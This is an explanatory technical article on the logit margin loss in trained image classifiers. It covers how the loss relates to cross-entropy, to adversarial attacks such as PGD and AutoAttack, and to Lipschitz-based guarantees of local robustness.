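# The logit margin loss as a measure of local robustness in trained classifiers

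## Logits, small perturbations and adversarial training

The logit margin loss on a labelled example is a trained classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right class. Researchers use it as an easily computed indication of how close the classifier's decision on that example is to changing. Test accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, does not capture this. It is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly, and an example counts the same whether its label would stay the same under a large change to the input or flip under a tiny one.

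Small changes to inputs can flip many of a classifier's labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. They then changed the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the network's error, and accuracy fell to 6.4%. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns that test accuracy alone may not be enough to judge a model. Accuracy under attack is a better guide, but, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, a total over a test set describes the model as a whole and does not show which individual decisions are fragile.

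### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K real numbers called logits, z_1(x) to z_K(x), one per class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and −1, the classifier predicts cat.

The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one, so that one can treat them as probabilities:

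p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

In the example, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class y. Here the loss is −log 0.705, or about 0.35. If the photograph had shown a dog, the same logits would have given a loss of about 1.35. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy over the unperturbed training examples.

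Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write cross-entropy directly in terms of logits, as −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves this expression unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a constant changes it. With logits of 20, 10 and −10, the prediction is still cat, but the probability of cat rises above 0.9999 and the loss falls below 0.0001. Two networks can therefore make identical decisions on every input while their losses, and the gaps between their logits, differ by any factor. This difference in scale causes problems for some attacks, as described below, and makes raw logits harder to compare between networks.

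### The decision boundary and the ball around a point

The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two largest logits tie. On one side of it the network in the example predicts cat, on the other side dog. The input margin of a point x is its distance to this boundary, or in other words the size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes the prediction ŷ:

d_in(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }

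The cat photograph has a gap of 1 between its two largest logits, but that alone does not fix its input margin. If the logits change steeply as the pixels change, a minute perturbation can close the gap. If they change slowly, only a large one can. (The Lipschitz constant of a logit, the most it can change per unit of change in the input, makes this precise.)

The input margin also depends on how we measure the size of δ. Most work on image classifiers uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L∞ ball of radius ε around x contains every input whose values each differ from the corresponding values of x by at most ε. This ball is a square for two input values and a cube for three.

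The usual radius for small colour images is ε = 8/255. An image file stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides these by 255 before passing them to the network. A radius of 8/255 lets each stored value change by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while every other value in the image changes independently.

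The experiments on logit margins repeatedly use three datasets of colour images, each image measuring 32 by 32 pixels and containing 3,072 values. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house fronts.

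A classifier is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball of radius ε around x. Equivalently, the input margin at x is larger than ε. This definition does not involve the true label, so a network can be robust at an input it misclassifies. Evaluations therefore normally require the prediction to be both stable and correct.

### Adversarial training

Standard training puts no pressure on what the network does between its training points. Adversarial training does, by replacing each training point with the worst point that an attacker could find in the ball around it. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, state the problem for N training points and network weights θ as

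min over θ of (1/N) Σ_n [ max over ‖δ_n‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ_CE(z(x_n + δ_n, θ), y_n) ]

where ℓ_CE is cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on the attacked points. Because the weights change at every step, the attack has to run afresh on every batch.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the ball and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss, clips any value that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats:

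δ_t = Π_ε( δ_(t−1) + η · sign ∇_δ ℓ_CE(z(x + δ_(t−1)), y) )

Here Π_ε denotes the clipping. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps of two pixel levels each, inside a ball of radius eight levels.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many separate local maxima there, so the case for using it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers, even though the maxima were far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found that training against PGD requires more network capacity than standard training. Their smallest MNIST networks, when trained against PGD, predicted one fixed class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task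 from unperturbed data.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test points that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified ε. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at a point, because the altered image is a counterexample. If the attack fails, the point might still not be robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of points at which the model is both correct and locally robust.

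The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the bound can change with the attack. It classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, with the same weights, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to standardise the attack so that results from different papers are comparable. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, and a point counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss built from the gap between logits, divided by another difference of logits so that rescaling the logits does not change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square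 Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

AutoAttack combines several attacks because a single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a network's logits are very large, the softmax probability of the true class is so close to one that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. PGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

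For 48 of 49 published models with deterministic predictions, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so PGD had already come close to AutoAttack's result on that network. Several of the defences with large drops were less robust than plain adversarial training.

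Smaller discrepancies persist in recent work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with their accuracies at ε = 4/255 on 1,000 images. One model scores 48.4% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scores 46.0% and 43.1%. The first model is therefore more accurate than the second under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack, although the AutoAttack difference is only seven images.

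RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, still uses AutoAttack as its test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed there for ε = 8/255 and found 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of the same or a similar architecture after standard training. The most robust model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so an attacker can flip its correct label on about 18% of the test images. Identifying those images requires attacking the test images individually.

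### Why the exact input margin is out of reach

The input margin would show how robust the classifier is at each image, but nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks in general. The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units, most commonly rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. If we knew which of the two each unit does, the network would reduce to a linear function and it would be easy to find a label-changing perturbation, but with n units there can be up to 2^n combinations.

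In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses their result to show that finding the worst perturbation in a box around a point, the inner problem of adversarial training, is NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case. In practice, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and they used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. But Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that checking a single data point on a network of that size, with just five inputs, can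 still take a few hours.

Approximating the true input margin is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of roughly ln n for a network with n neurons. Their theorem covers the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, so it does not directly apply to the L∞ balls used here.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest whose CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but they still write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The contest's CIFAR-10 task for vision transformers, a newer type of network, uses deliberately shallow and narrow models and a radius of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.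 Verifying a network at a fixed ε is also easier than finding the input margin, because it only requires checking whether the label can change within one ball. Finding the margin requires repeating that check on larger and smaller balls to locate the radius at which the answer changes.

Attacks can give an upper bound on the input margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by finding any perturbation that changes it. They require less computation than exact verification but are still slow. With the settings of Croce and Hein, an image on which every part of AutoAttack fails takes up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries to the network. Computing the logits takes one forward pass, which the network already runs to make its prediction.

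## How the logit margin loss is defined and computed

For an input x with true label y, the logit margin loss is

ℓ_LM(x, y) = [ max over k ≠ y of z_k(x) ] − z_y(x)

Only the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class affect ℓ_LM. The loss is negative when the true class has the largest logit, so the network classifies x correctly, and positive when some wrong class has a larger logit, so the network misclassifies x. Adding a constant to every logit leaves ℓ_LM unchanged, while multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies ℓ_LM by that constant.

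Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, with the true class first. The largest wrong-class logit is 1.2, so ℓ_LM = 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 and the prediction is correct. An attacker then perturbs the image, and the logits become 1.4, 1.5 and −0.4. Now ℓ_LM = 1.5 − 1.4 = +0.1, and the prediction is wrong. The loss rose by 0.9 because the true class's logit fell by 0.6 and the second class's logit rose by 0.3.

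When ℓ_LM = 0, the true class y ties with the strongest wrong class. The inputs where this happens form the border of the region that the network assigns to y, which is only part of the decision boundary. On the rest of the boundary, two wrong classes tie for the largest logit, and ℓ_LM is positive. A photograph of a cat that the network labels as a dog can therefore be very close to the border between dog and truck while its ℓ_LM is far from zero.

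*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines a point's distance from an error as the size of the smallest δ for which ℓ_LM(x + δ, y) ≥ 0. For a correctly classified point, this distance equals the input margin. For a misclassified point it is zero, since no perturbation is needed, whereas the input margin is still positive because it measures the distance to any change of prediction.

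### Where the name and the quantity come from

The name comes from the same paper by Ding and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, which proposes a way to train networks with large input margins. Kanai and colleagues adopted the name when they used the quantity to compare training methods.

A common form of the multiclass support vector machine, a type of classifier that predates deep networks, penalises the same difference between scores as the logit margin loss whenever that difference rises above −1. In a linear classifier, a simple formula converts score differences into distances from the boundary, but deep networks have no such formula.

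The same difference appears in attacks. Croce and Hein attribute the loss −z_y + max over i ≠ y of z_i, which is ℓ_LM with the terms in a different order, to Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack. When an attacker maximises this loss over the ball around x, the maximum is positive exactly when the ball contains a misclassified input (leaving ties aside). Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes.

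The name "Carlini–Wagner loss" refers to different functions in different papers. Ding and colleagues use min(ℓ_LM, 0) and note that it has the same gradient as ℓ_LM as long as the prediction is correct. When the prediction is wrong, their version stays at zero, so a histogram of it would not show how far the wrong class leads.

### Conflicting conventions

The logit margin is the negative of the logit margin loss, so it is the signed difference z_y minus the largest wrong-class logit. In the example it is 0.8 for the original image and −0.1 for the attacked copy. Kanai and colleagues, however, use "logit margin" for the absolute value |ℓ_LM|. Under their definition, an image classified correctly by 3 and one misclassified by 3 have the same logit margin, and "increasing the logit margin" of a misclassified image would, read literally, make the error worse. Their histograms avoid this problem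 because they plot the signed loss and colour the errors red.

The word "margin" on its own is also ambiguous. Ding and colleagues use it only for the distance to the decision boundary in input space, while Kanai and colleagues use it only for the gap between logits.

Some papers measure the gap from the predicted class instead of the true one, by subtracting the second-largest logit from the largest. This gap requires no label, so it can be computed for new inputs after deployment. It equals the logit margin when the prediction is correct, but it is never negative, so it cannot show that a prediction is wrong. It also differs from the absolute value of the logit margin, |ℓ_LM|. If the logits are 0, 3 and 2.9 and the first class is the true one, |ℓ_LM| is 3, but the gap is 0.1.

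PAC-Bayesian theory, which derives upper bounds on a classifier's error on unseen data, uses "margin loss" for a different kind of quantity. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, define it, for a threshold γ, as the probability that

z_y(x) ≤ γ + max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

The PAC-Bayesian margin loss is the share of examples in a dataset with ℓ_LM ≥ −γ. In a histogram of ℓ_LM over the training set, this is the fraction of examples at or to the right of −γ. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary error rate. A robust version uses the logits at the worst perturbation of each input. The bounds that Jin and colleagues discuss add a second term to the margin loss. Increasing γ shrinks this term but counts more examples as failures.

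Papers also differ in how they treat exact ties. Kanai and colleagues count ℓ_LM = 0 as correct, while Ding and colleagues count it as an error. This seldom affects a measurement because exact ties between floating-point logits are rare.

### The link to cross-entropy

Standard training and the usual form of adversarial training minimise cross-entropy, so it is useful to know how closely cross-entropy and ℓ_LM determine each other. Moving z_y inside the logarithm in −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j) gives

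ℓ_CE = log( 1 + Σ_(k≠y) e^(z_k − z_y) )

The sum has K − 1 positive terms, one for each wrong class, and the largest is e^(ℓ_LM). The sum is therefore at least e^(ℓ_LM) and at most K − 1 times as much, which means that

log(1 + e^(ℓ_LM)) ≤ ℓ_CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) e^(ℓ_LM))

With two classes the bounds coincide, and cross-entropy is a function of the logit margin loss. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use this case as an illustration in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. For logits t and 0, the margin loss is −t and cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−t)).

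With more than two classes, the same ℓ_LM is compatible with a range of cross-entropies. If ℓ_LM = 0 and there are ten classes, cross-entropy falls toward log 2 ≈ 0.69 when the other eight logits are far below the two that tie, and reaches its maximum of log 10 ≈ 2.30 when all ten logits are equal. For 100 classes, the maximum is log 100 ≈ 4.61.

The bounds also imply that a cross-entropy below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction and one above log K guarantees an error. Between these values, cross-entropy does not determine whether the prediction is correct, and a misclassified image can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one. For example, a ten-class network might give the true class a logit of 0 on two images. On the first image, all nine wrong classes have a logit of −0.5, so the prediction is correct, with an ℓ_LM of −0.5 and a cross-entropy of 1.87. On the second,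 one wrong class has a logit of 0.5 and the other eight have −10, so the prediction is wrong, with an ℓ_LM of +0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.97.

The logit margin loss also separates confident predictions more clearly than cross-entropy does. With ten classes, a point at ℓ_LM = −5 has a cross-entropy between 0.007 and 0.059, and a point at −10 has one below 0.0005, so both would appear close to zero in a histogram of cross-entropy.

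### Variants of the logit margin loss

Several related quantities also compare the true class with the wrong ones. The table shows them for the earlier example, for the same logits multiplied by 5, and for the attacked copy.

| Logits (true class first) | ℓ_LM | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Soft logit margin loss | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.2, −0.5 | −0.80 | 0.43 | 0.36 | −0.63 | −0.32 |
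| 10, 6, −2.5 | −4.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 | −4.00 | −0.32 |
| 1.4, 1.5, −0.4 | +0.10 | 0.82 | −0.05 | +0.24 | +0.05 |

The probability margin is the softmax probability of the true class, p_y, minus the largest probability of a wrong class. Kanai and colleagues describe its use in MAIL, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to samples near the decision boundary. The largest wrong-class probability is e^(ℓ_LM) times p_y, so the probability margin equals p_y(1 − e^(ℓ_LM)). It is zero where ℓ_LM is zero and has the opposite sign elsewhere. Unlike ℓ_LM, it always lies between −1 and 1, and it flattens out near 1 for confident correct predictions. It still depends on the scale of the logits. For example, multiplying them by 5 changes no prediction but can raise the probability margin from 0.36 to 0.96.

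The soft logit margin loss replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

ℓ_SLM(x, y) = log Σ_(k≠y) e^(z_k) − z_y

Ding and colleagues introduced the soft version because training on ℓ_LM itself was unstable. The gradient of the maximum jumps whenever a different wrong class gets the largest logit, and it carries no information about the other wrong classes. They proved that the soft version is never below ℓ_LM and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes and 4.60 for 100.

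This excess moves the zero point of the soft loss to where the wrong-class exponentials add up to e^(z_y), which is where the true class has a probability of exactly one half. A ten-class network can classify a sample correctly by giving the true class a probability of 0.3 and every other class a probability well below that, but the soft loss is still positive. Cross-entropy is a strictly increasing function of the soft loss, ℓ_CE = log(1 + e^(ℓ_SLM)), so the two losses rank samples in the same order and neither separates correct predictions from errors.

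The two losses are also similar for an attacker. Ding and colleagues show that the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the soft loss multiplied by 1 − p_y. For the L∞ norm, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so both losses produce the same perturbation in exact arithmetic. In practice, the factor 1 − p_y causes the rounding failure described earlier, which affects only cross-entropy.

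The difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, is the rescaling-proof loss behind one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. Croce and Hein divide the logit margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR(x, y) = ℓ_LM(x, y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are those two logits. Multiplying all logits by 5 multiplies the numerator and denominator alike, so the ratio stays at −0.32. For a correctly classified point it lies between −1 and 0. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which compares the true class with one chosen wrong class at a time and replaces z_(3) with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

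DLR is better suited to attacks, which need a usable gradient at any scale, than to comparing samples. The denominator is different for each input, so dividing by it also cancels differences in scale between inputs to the same network. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give a DLR of −1, and so do logits of 0.1, 0 and 0, although the second prediction is nearly a tie.

### Measuring it on a trained network

Researchers usually compute ℓ_LM for every point in a dataset and plot the values as a histogram. The procedure is short:

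1. Choose a checkpoint, meaning the network's weights as saved at some stage of training.
2. Choose training points or test points.
3. Choose whether to use each clean input x or a PGD example x'.
4. Run the network on the chosen inputs and record the logits.
5. For each input, subtract the true-class logit from the largest wrong-class logit, and keep the sign.

If a system outputs only softmax probabilities, the difference of their logarithms gives the same margin as the difference of the logits. Computing the loss on PGD examples instead of clean inputs adds ten forward and ten backward passes per image for a ten-step attack, or 500,000 of each for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

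The shape of the histogram can depend on the checkpoint. Kanai and colleagues plot results for the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and for the epoch with the highest robust accuracy under PGD. On SVHN, the histogram for their adversarially trained network had two peaks after 100 epochs and one after 200. A comparison between methods should therefore use the same rule to choose each method's checkpoint.

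The loss can be computed on training points to show how well a method has fitted the examples it optimised, or on test points to show whether that fit carries over to new images. Kanai and colleagues used training points to study the effect of reweighting individual training examples. A network can have wide margins on its training images and narrow ones on new images, so a histogram of training points does not directly describe robustness on unseen data.

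When computed at the clean input x, ℓ_LM describes a single prediction and gives no information about the surrounding ball. A positive value at x', the input after an attack, proves that the ball contains a misclassified input. Kanai and colleagues plot clean inputs for standard training but PGD examples for every other method, so their histogram for standard training is not directly comparable with the rest. Attacking those clean inputs would shift it to the right.

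A negative value at x' does not rule out a misclassified point elsewhere in the ball, because a poor attack can leave ℓ_LM far below its highest value there. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound for the same reason. For GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to training points that PGD flips in few steps, Kanai and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 62.0% on CIFAR-10 test images under 100-step PGD and 37.7% under AutoAttack. So on at least 24% of the test images, PGD ended at a correctly classified point although the ball contained a misclassified one. The gap was much smaller for ordinary adversarial training, with accuracies of 52.5% and 48.0%. The same attack can therefore underestimate the highest ℓ_LM far more for one network than for another, which distorts any comparison of their histograms.

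Ding and colleagues found a possible cause of weak attacks by plotting ℓ_LM along the straight line from an image to its perturbed copy. The curves were very flat for a network trained only on perturbed copies of the images it classified correctly, and this flatness makes it harder for PGD to find a perturbation that causes an error. The network's robust accuracy was 53.70% under PGD on its own gradients but 46.31% when they also used perturbations computed on other networks. Adding a loss on clean images made the curves steeper and reduced the difference to 3.02 percentage points.

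PGD also normally searches for high cross-entropy rather than high ℓ_LM, and the two ten-class images above show that higher cross-entropy need not mean higher ℓ_LM. If both sets of logits occurred within one ball, an attack that maximised cross-entropy would return the correctly classified input. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and colleagues that even an exact maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an existing adversarial example in this way.

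Croce and Hein ran their step-size-free version of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, and the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Someone who wants ℓ_LM at a near-worst point should therefore maximise ℓ_LM or DLR as well as cross-entropy, and keep the highest ℓ_LM from all the runs.

It is better to keep the individual values of the logit margin loss than to average them. Suppose one network has ℓ_LM = −0.1 at the worst perturbation of each of ten images, and another has +0.1 on nine of them and −10 on the tenth. The second network has the lower average, −0.91 against −0.1, even though it is robust on only one image and the first is robust on all ten. More generally, Le and colleagues proved that the average loss after an adversary has moved the data within a fixed budget always ranks classifiers in the same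 order as robust accuracy only if, for each label, the loss takes one constant value on all correct predictions and a higher constant value on all errors. The logit margin loss does not meet this condition because it varies among correct predictions.

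## From a logit margin to a guarantee around a point

An image's distance from the decision boundary depends on both its logit margin and how fast the logits change around it. Proving local robustness from a margin therefore also requires a limit on that rate of change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have a known limit, warns that a standard network can have a much larger margin at a sample than one of these networks, yet its margin can fall to zero over a far shorter distance. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise proves that a sample with a very large margin can lie in an unstable region.

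### How fast a logit can change

The Lipschitz constant L_k of the logit z_k limits how far apart its values at two inputs can be:

|z_k(x_1) − z_k(x_2)| ≤ L_k ‖x_1 − x_2‖∞ for all x_1 and x_2

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes a Lipschitz constant as a bound on the function's slope. If L_k = 10, changing every pixel value by up to 8/255 changes the logit by at most 10 × 8/255, or about 0.31. Any number larger than a valid constant is also valid, but the smallest one gives the strongest guarantee.

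The constant depends on the norm. For a linear logit, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the L∞ constant is the sum of the absolute weights, because an attacker can move every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the logit. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, and its constant is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an image with 3,072 values, the L∞ constant can be up to √3072 ≈ 55 times the L2 constant.

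### The guarantee and its proof

Kanai and colleagues prove that if the clean point x satisfies

ℓ_LM(x, y) ≤ −(max_k L_k + L_y) ε

then no perturbation of size at most ε changes its label. The proof assumes the worst that the constants allow for both logits at once:

1. Take any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The true-class logit falls by at most L_y ε, so z_y(x + δ) ≥ z_y(x) − L_y ε.
2. The logit of a wrong class k rises by at most L_k ε, so z_k(x + δ) ≤ z_k(x) + L_k ε.
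3. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives z_k(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ≤ z_k(x) − z_y(x) + (L_k + L_y) ε.
4. Replace z_k(x) with the largest wrong-class logit at x, and L_k with the largest constant of any class. Neither replacement can lower the right-hand side, which becomes ℓ_LM(x, y) + (max_k L_k + L_y) ε.
5. This bound holds for every wrong class, including the one with the largest logit at x + δ. Therefore ℓ_LM(x + δ, y) ≤ ℓ_LM(x, y) + (max_k L_k + L_y) ε.
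6. By assumption, the right-hand side is at most zero, so no wrong class has a larger logit than y at x + δ.

If the assumption holds with equality, the proof allows a tie at x + δ, which Kanai and colleagues count as correct. A strict inequality rules out ties.

Solving the condition for ε gives a radius within which the label cannot change:

r(x) = −ℓ_LM(x, y) / (max_k L_k + L_y)

For a correctly classified point, r(x) is a lower bound on the input margin.

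The proof requires the logit margin loss at the clean point x, the centre of the ball, rather than at a PGD example. A PGD example x' can differ from another point in the ball by up to 2ε in a pixel value, so a margin measured at x' would have to reach twice the threshold, 2(max_k L_k + L_y) ε, to guarantee the label throughout the ball.

### Potentially misclassified samples

Kanai and colleagues call x a potentially misclassified sample if

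ℓ_LM(x, y) > −(max_k L_k + L_y) ε

or, in other words, if its logit margin is too small for the proof to go through. The test is one-sided. If a sample passes, the network is both correct and locally robust there. If it fails, the network may already misclassify it or an adversarial example may exist within ε, but the sample may also be perfectly robust, with constants too large to prove it.

If the constants are valid, the share of samples that pass is a lower bound on the share at which the network is correct and locally robust. Robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the true share lies between the two.

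Kanai and colleagues also write that large logit margins or small Lipschitz constants are necessary for robustness. But their proposition shows only that a large enough margin relative to the constants is sufficient. When the margin is too small, the proposition doesn't determine whether the classifier is robust.

For example, suppose a network with three classes has L = 10 for the true class and L = 12 and L = 8 for the two wrong classes. At ε = 8/255, the threshold is (12 + 10) × 8/255 ≈ 0.69. An image with a logit margin of 0.8 passes, and an image with a margin of 0.5 is potentially misclassified.

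Now multiply every logit by 5. The margins, the Lipschitz constants and the threshold all grow fivefold.

| Logits | Logit margin | Threshold at ε = 8/255 | Guaranteed radius r(x) | Result at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.69 | 9.3/255 | Label guaranteed |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.8/255 | Potentially misclassified |
| Multiplied by 5 | 4.0 | 3.45 | 9.3/255 | Label guaranteed |
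| Multiplied by 5 | 2.5 | 3.45 | 5.8/255 | Potentially misclassified |

The image with a margin of 0.8 in the original network has a guarantee at 8/255, while the image with a margin of 2.5 in the rescaled network does not, so ranking the two by raw margin would put them in the wrong order. Comparing margins between any two networks has the same problem unless the networks have similar Lipschitz constants or one divides each margin by its network's constant.

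### Tighter versions of the bound

The threshold of Kanai and colleagues is simple because it pairs the smallest gap with the largest constant, but these can belong to different classes. In the three-class example, suppose the true class leads the class with L = 8 by 0.6 and the class with L = 12 by 0.7. The logit margin is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.69, so the sample counts as potentially misclassified. Checking each class against its own constant shows that the label is safe. For the class with L = 8, the required gap is (8 + 10) × 8/255 ≈ 0.56 and the actual gap is 0.6. For the class with L = 12, the required gap is 0.69 and the actual gap is 0.7. The class with the second-largest logit also need not have the smallest guaranteed radius. Here its radius is 8.5/255, while the radius for the class in third place is 8.1/255.

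Adding L_k and L_y is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one perturbation can both lower the true-class logit and raise the wrong-class logit as much as possible. Consider a network with two input values and linear logits. The weights are (6, 4) for the true class and (7, −5) and (3, 5) for the wrong ones, so the constants are again 10, 12 and 8. An attacker must decrease both inputs to lower the true-class logit as much as possible, but must increase the first input and decrease the second to raise the logit with weights (7, −5) as much as possible. One perturbation cannot do both, because it would have to decrease and increase the first input at the same time.

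A tighter bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_y − z_k, which never exceeds L_y + L_k. For the class with weights (7, −5), the difference has weights (−1, 9) and a constant of 10 instead of 22. For the class with weights (3, 5), it has weights (3, −1) and a constant of 4 instead of 18. At ε = 8/255, the logit gaps to these two classes only need to be 0.31 and 0.13. An image with a logit margin of 0.5 is therefore robust, although the original test flags it.

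The idea goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They divide the gap to each wrong class by a constant for that difference, which they call the cross-Lipschitz constant, and take the smallest result:

r(x) = min over k ≠ y of (z_y(x) − z_k(x)) / L_yk

Their constant L_yk is also local. The proof compares x only with points in a ball around it, so the constant has to hold only in that ball, provided that r(x) does not exceed the ball's radius. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. These transitions make the global constant large, even though a local constant can stay small for images far from any transition.

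Their theorem requires logits with continuous derivatives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation assuming only that the logits are Lipschitz continuous. The bound therefore also applies to ReLU networks, whose logits may not be differentiable where a unit switches on or off.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, also derive a lower bound from prediction margins and Lipschitz constants, with a calculation cheap enough for large networks. The usual L2 version of the bound uses a single constant L for the whole vector of logits:

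r(x) = (logit margin at x) / (√2 L)

The factor is √2 because L limits the combined change of all the logits. If the true-class logit falls by a and a wrong-class logit rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², so the gap between them shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. Bounding each logit separately with constant L would allow the gap to shrink by 2L‖δ‖, so the combined bound gives a guaranteed radius about 41% larger.

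### Obtaining the constants

All these bounds require an upper limit on the slope of a deep network, which is hard to compute. A common approach multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each then give 2^10 = 1,024, even if no input causes the maximum stretch in every layer. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) says the resulting certificates may be very loose, because the bound on the constant may be far above its true value and because even the true constant describes only the worst case.

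The looseness comes from particular networks and bounds and is not inherent in the method. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* proves that if training points with different labels lie more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c labels them all correctly under every perturbation smaller than c/2. It argues that the methods of 2018 fell short mainly because they underfitted. Their certificates were about as weak on training data as on validation data, and larger networks and longer training barely helped.

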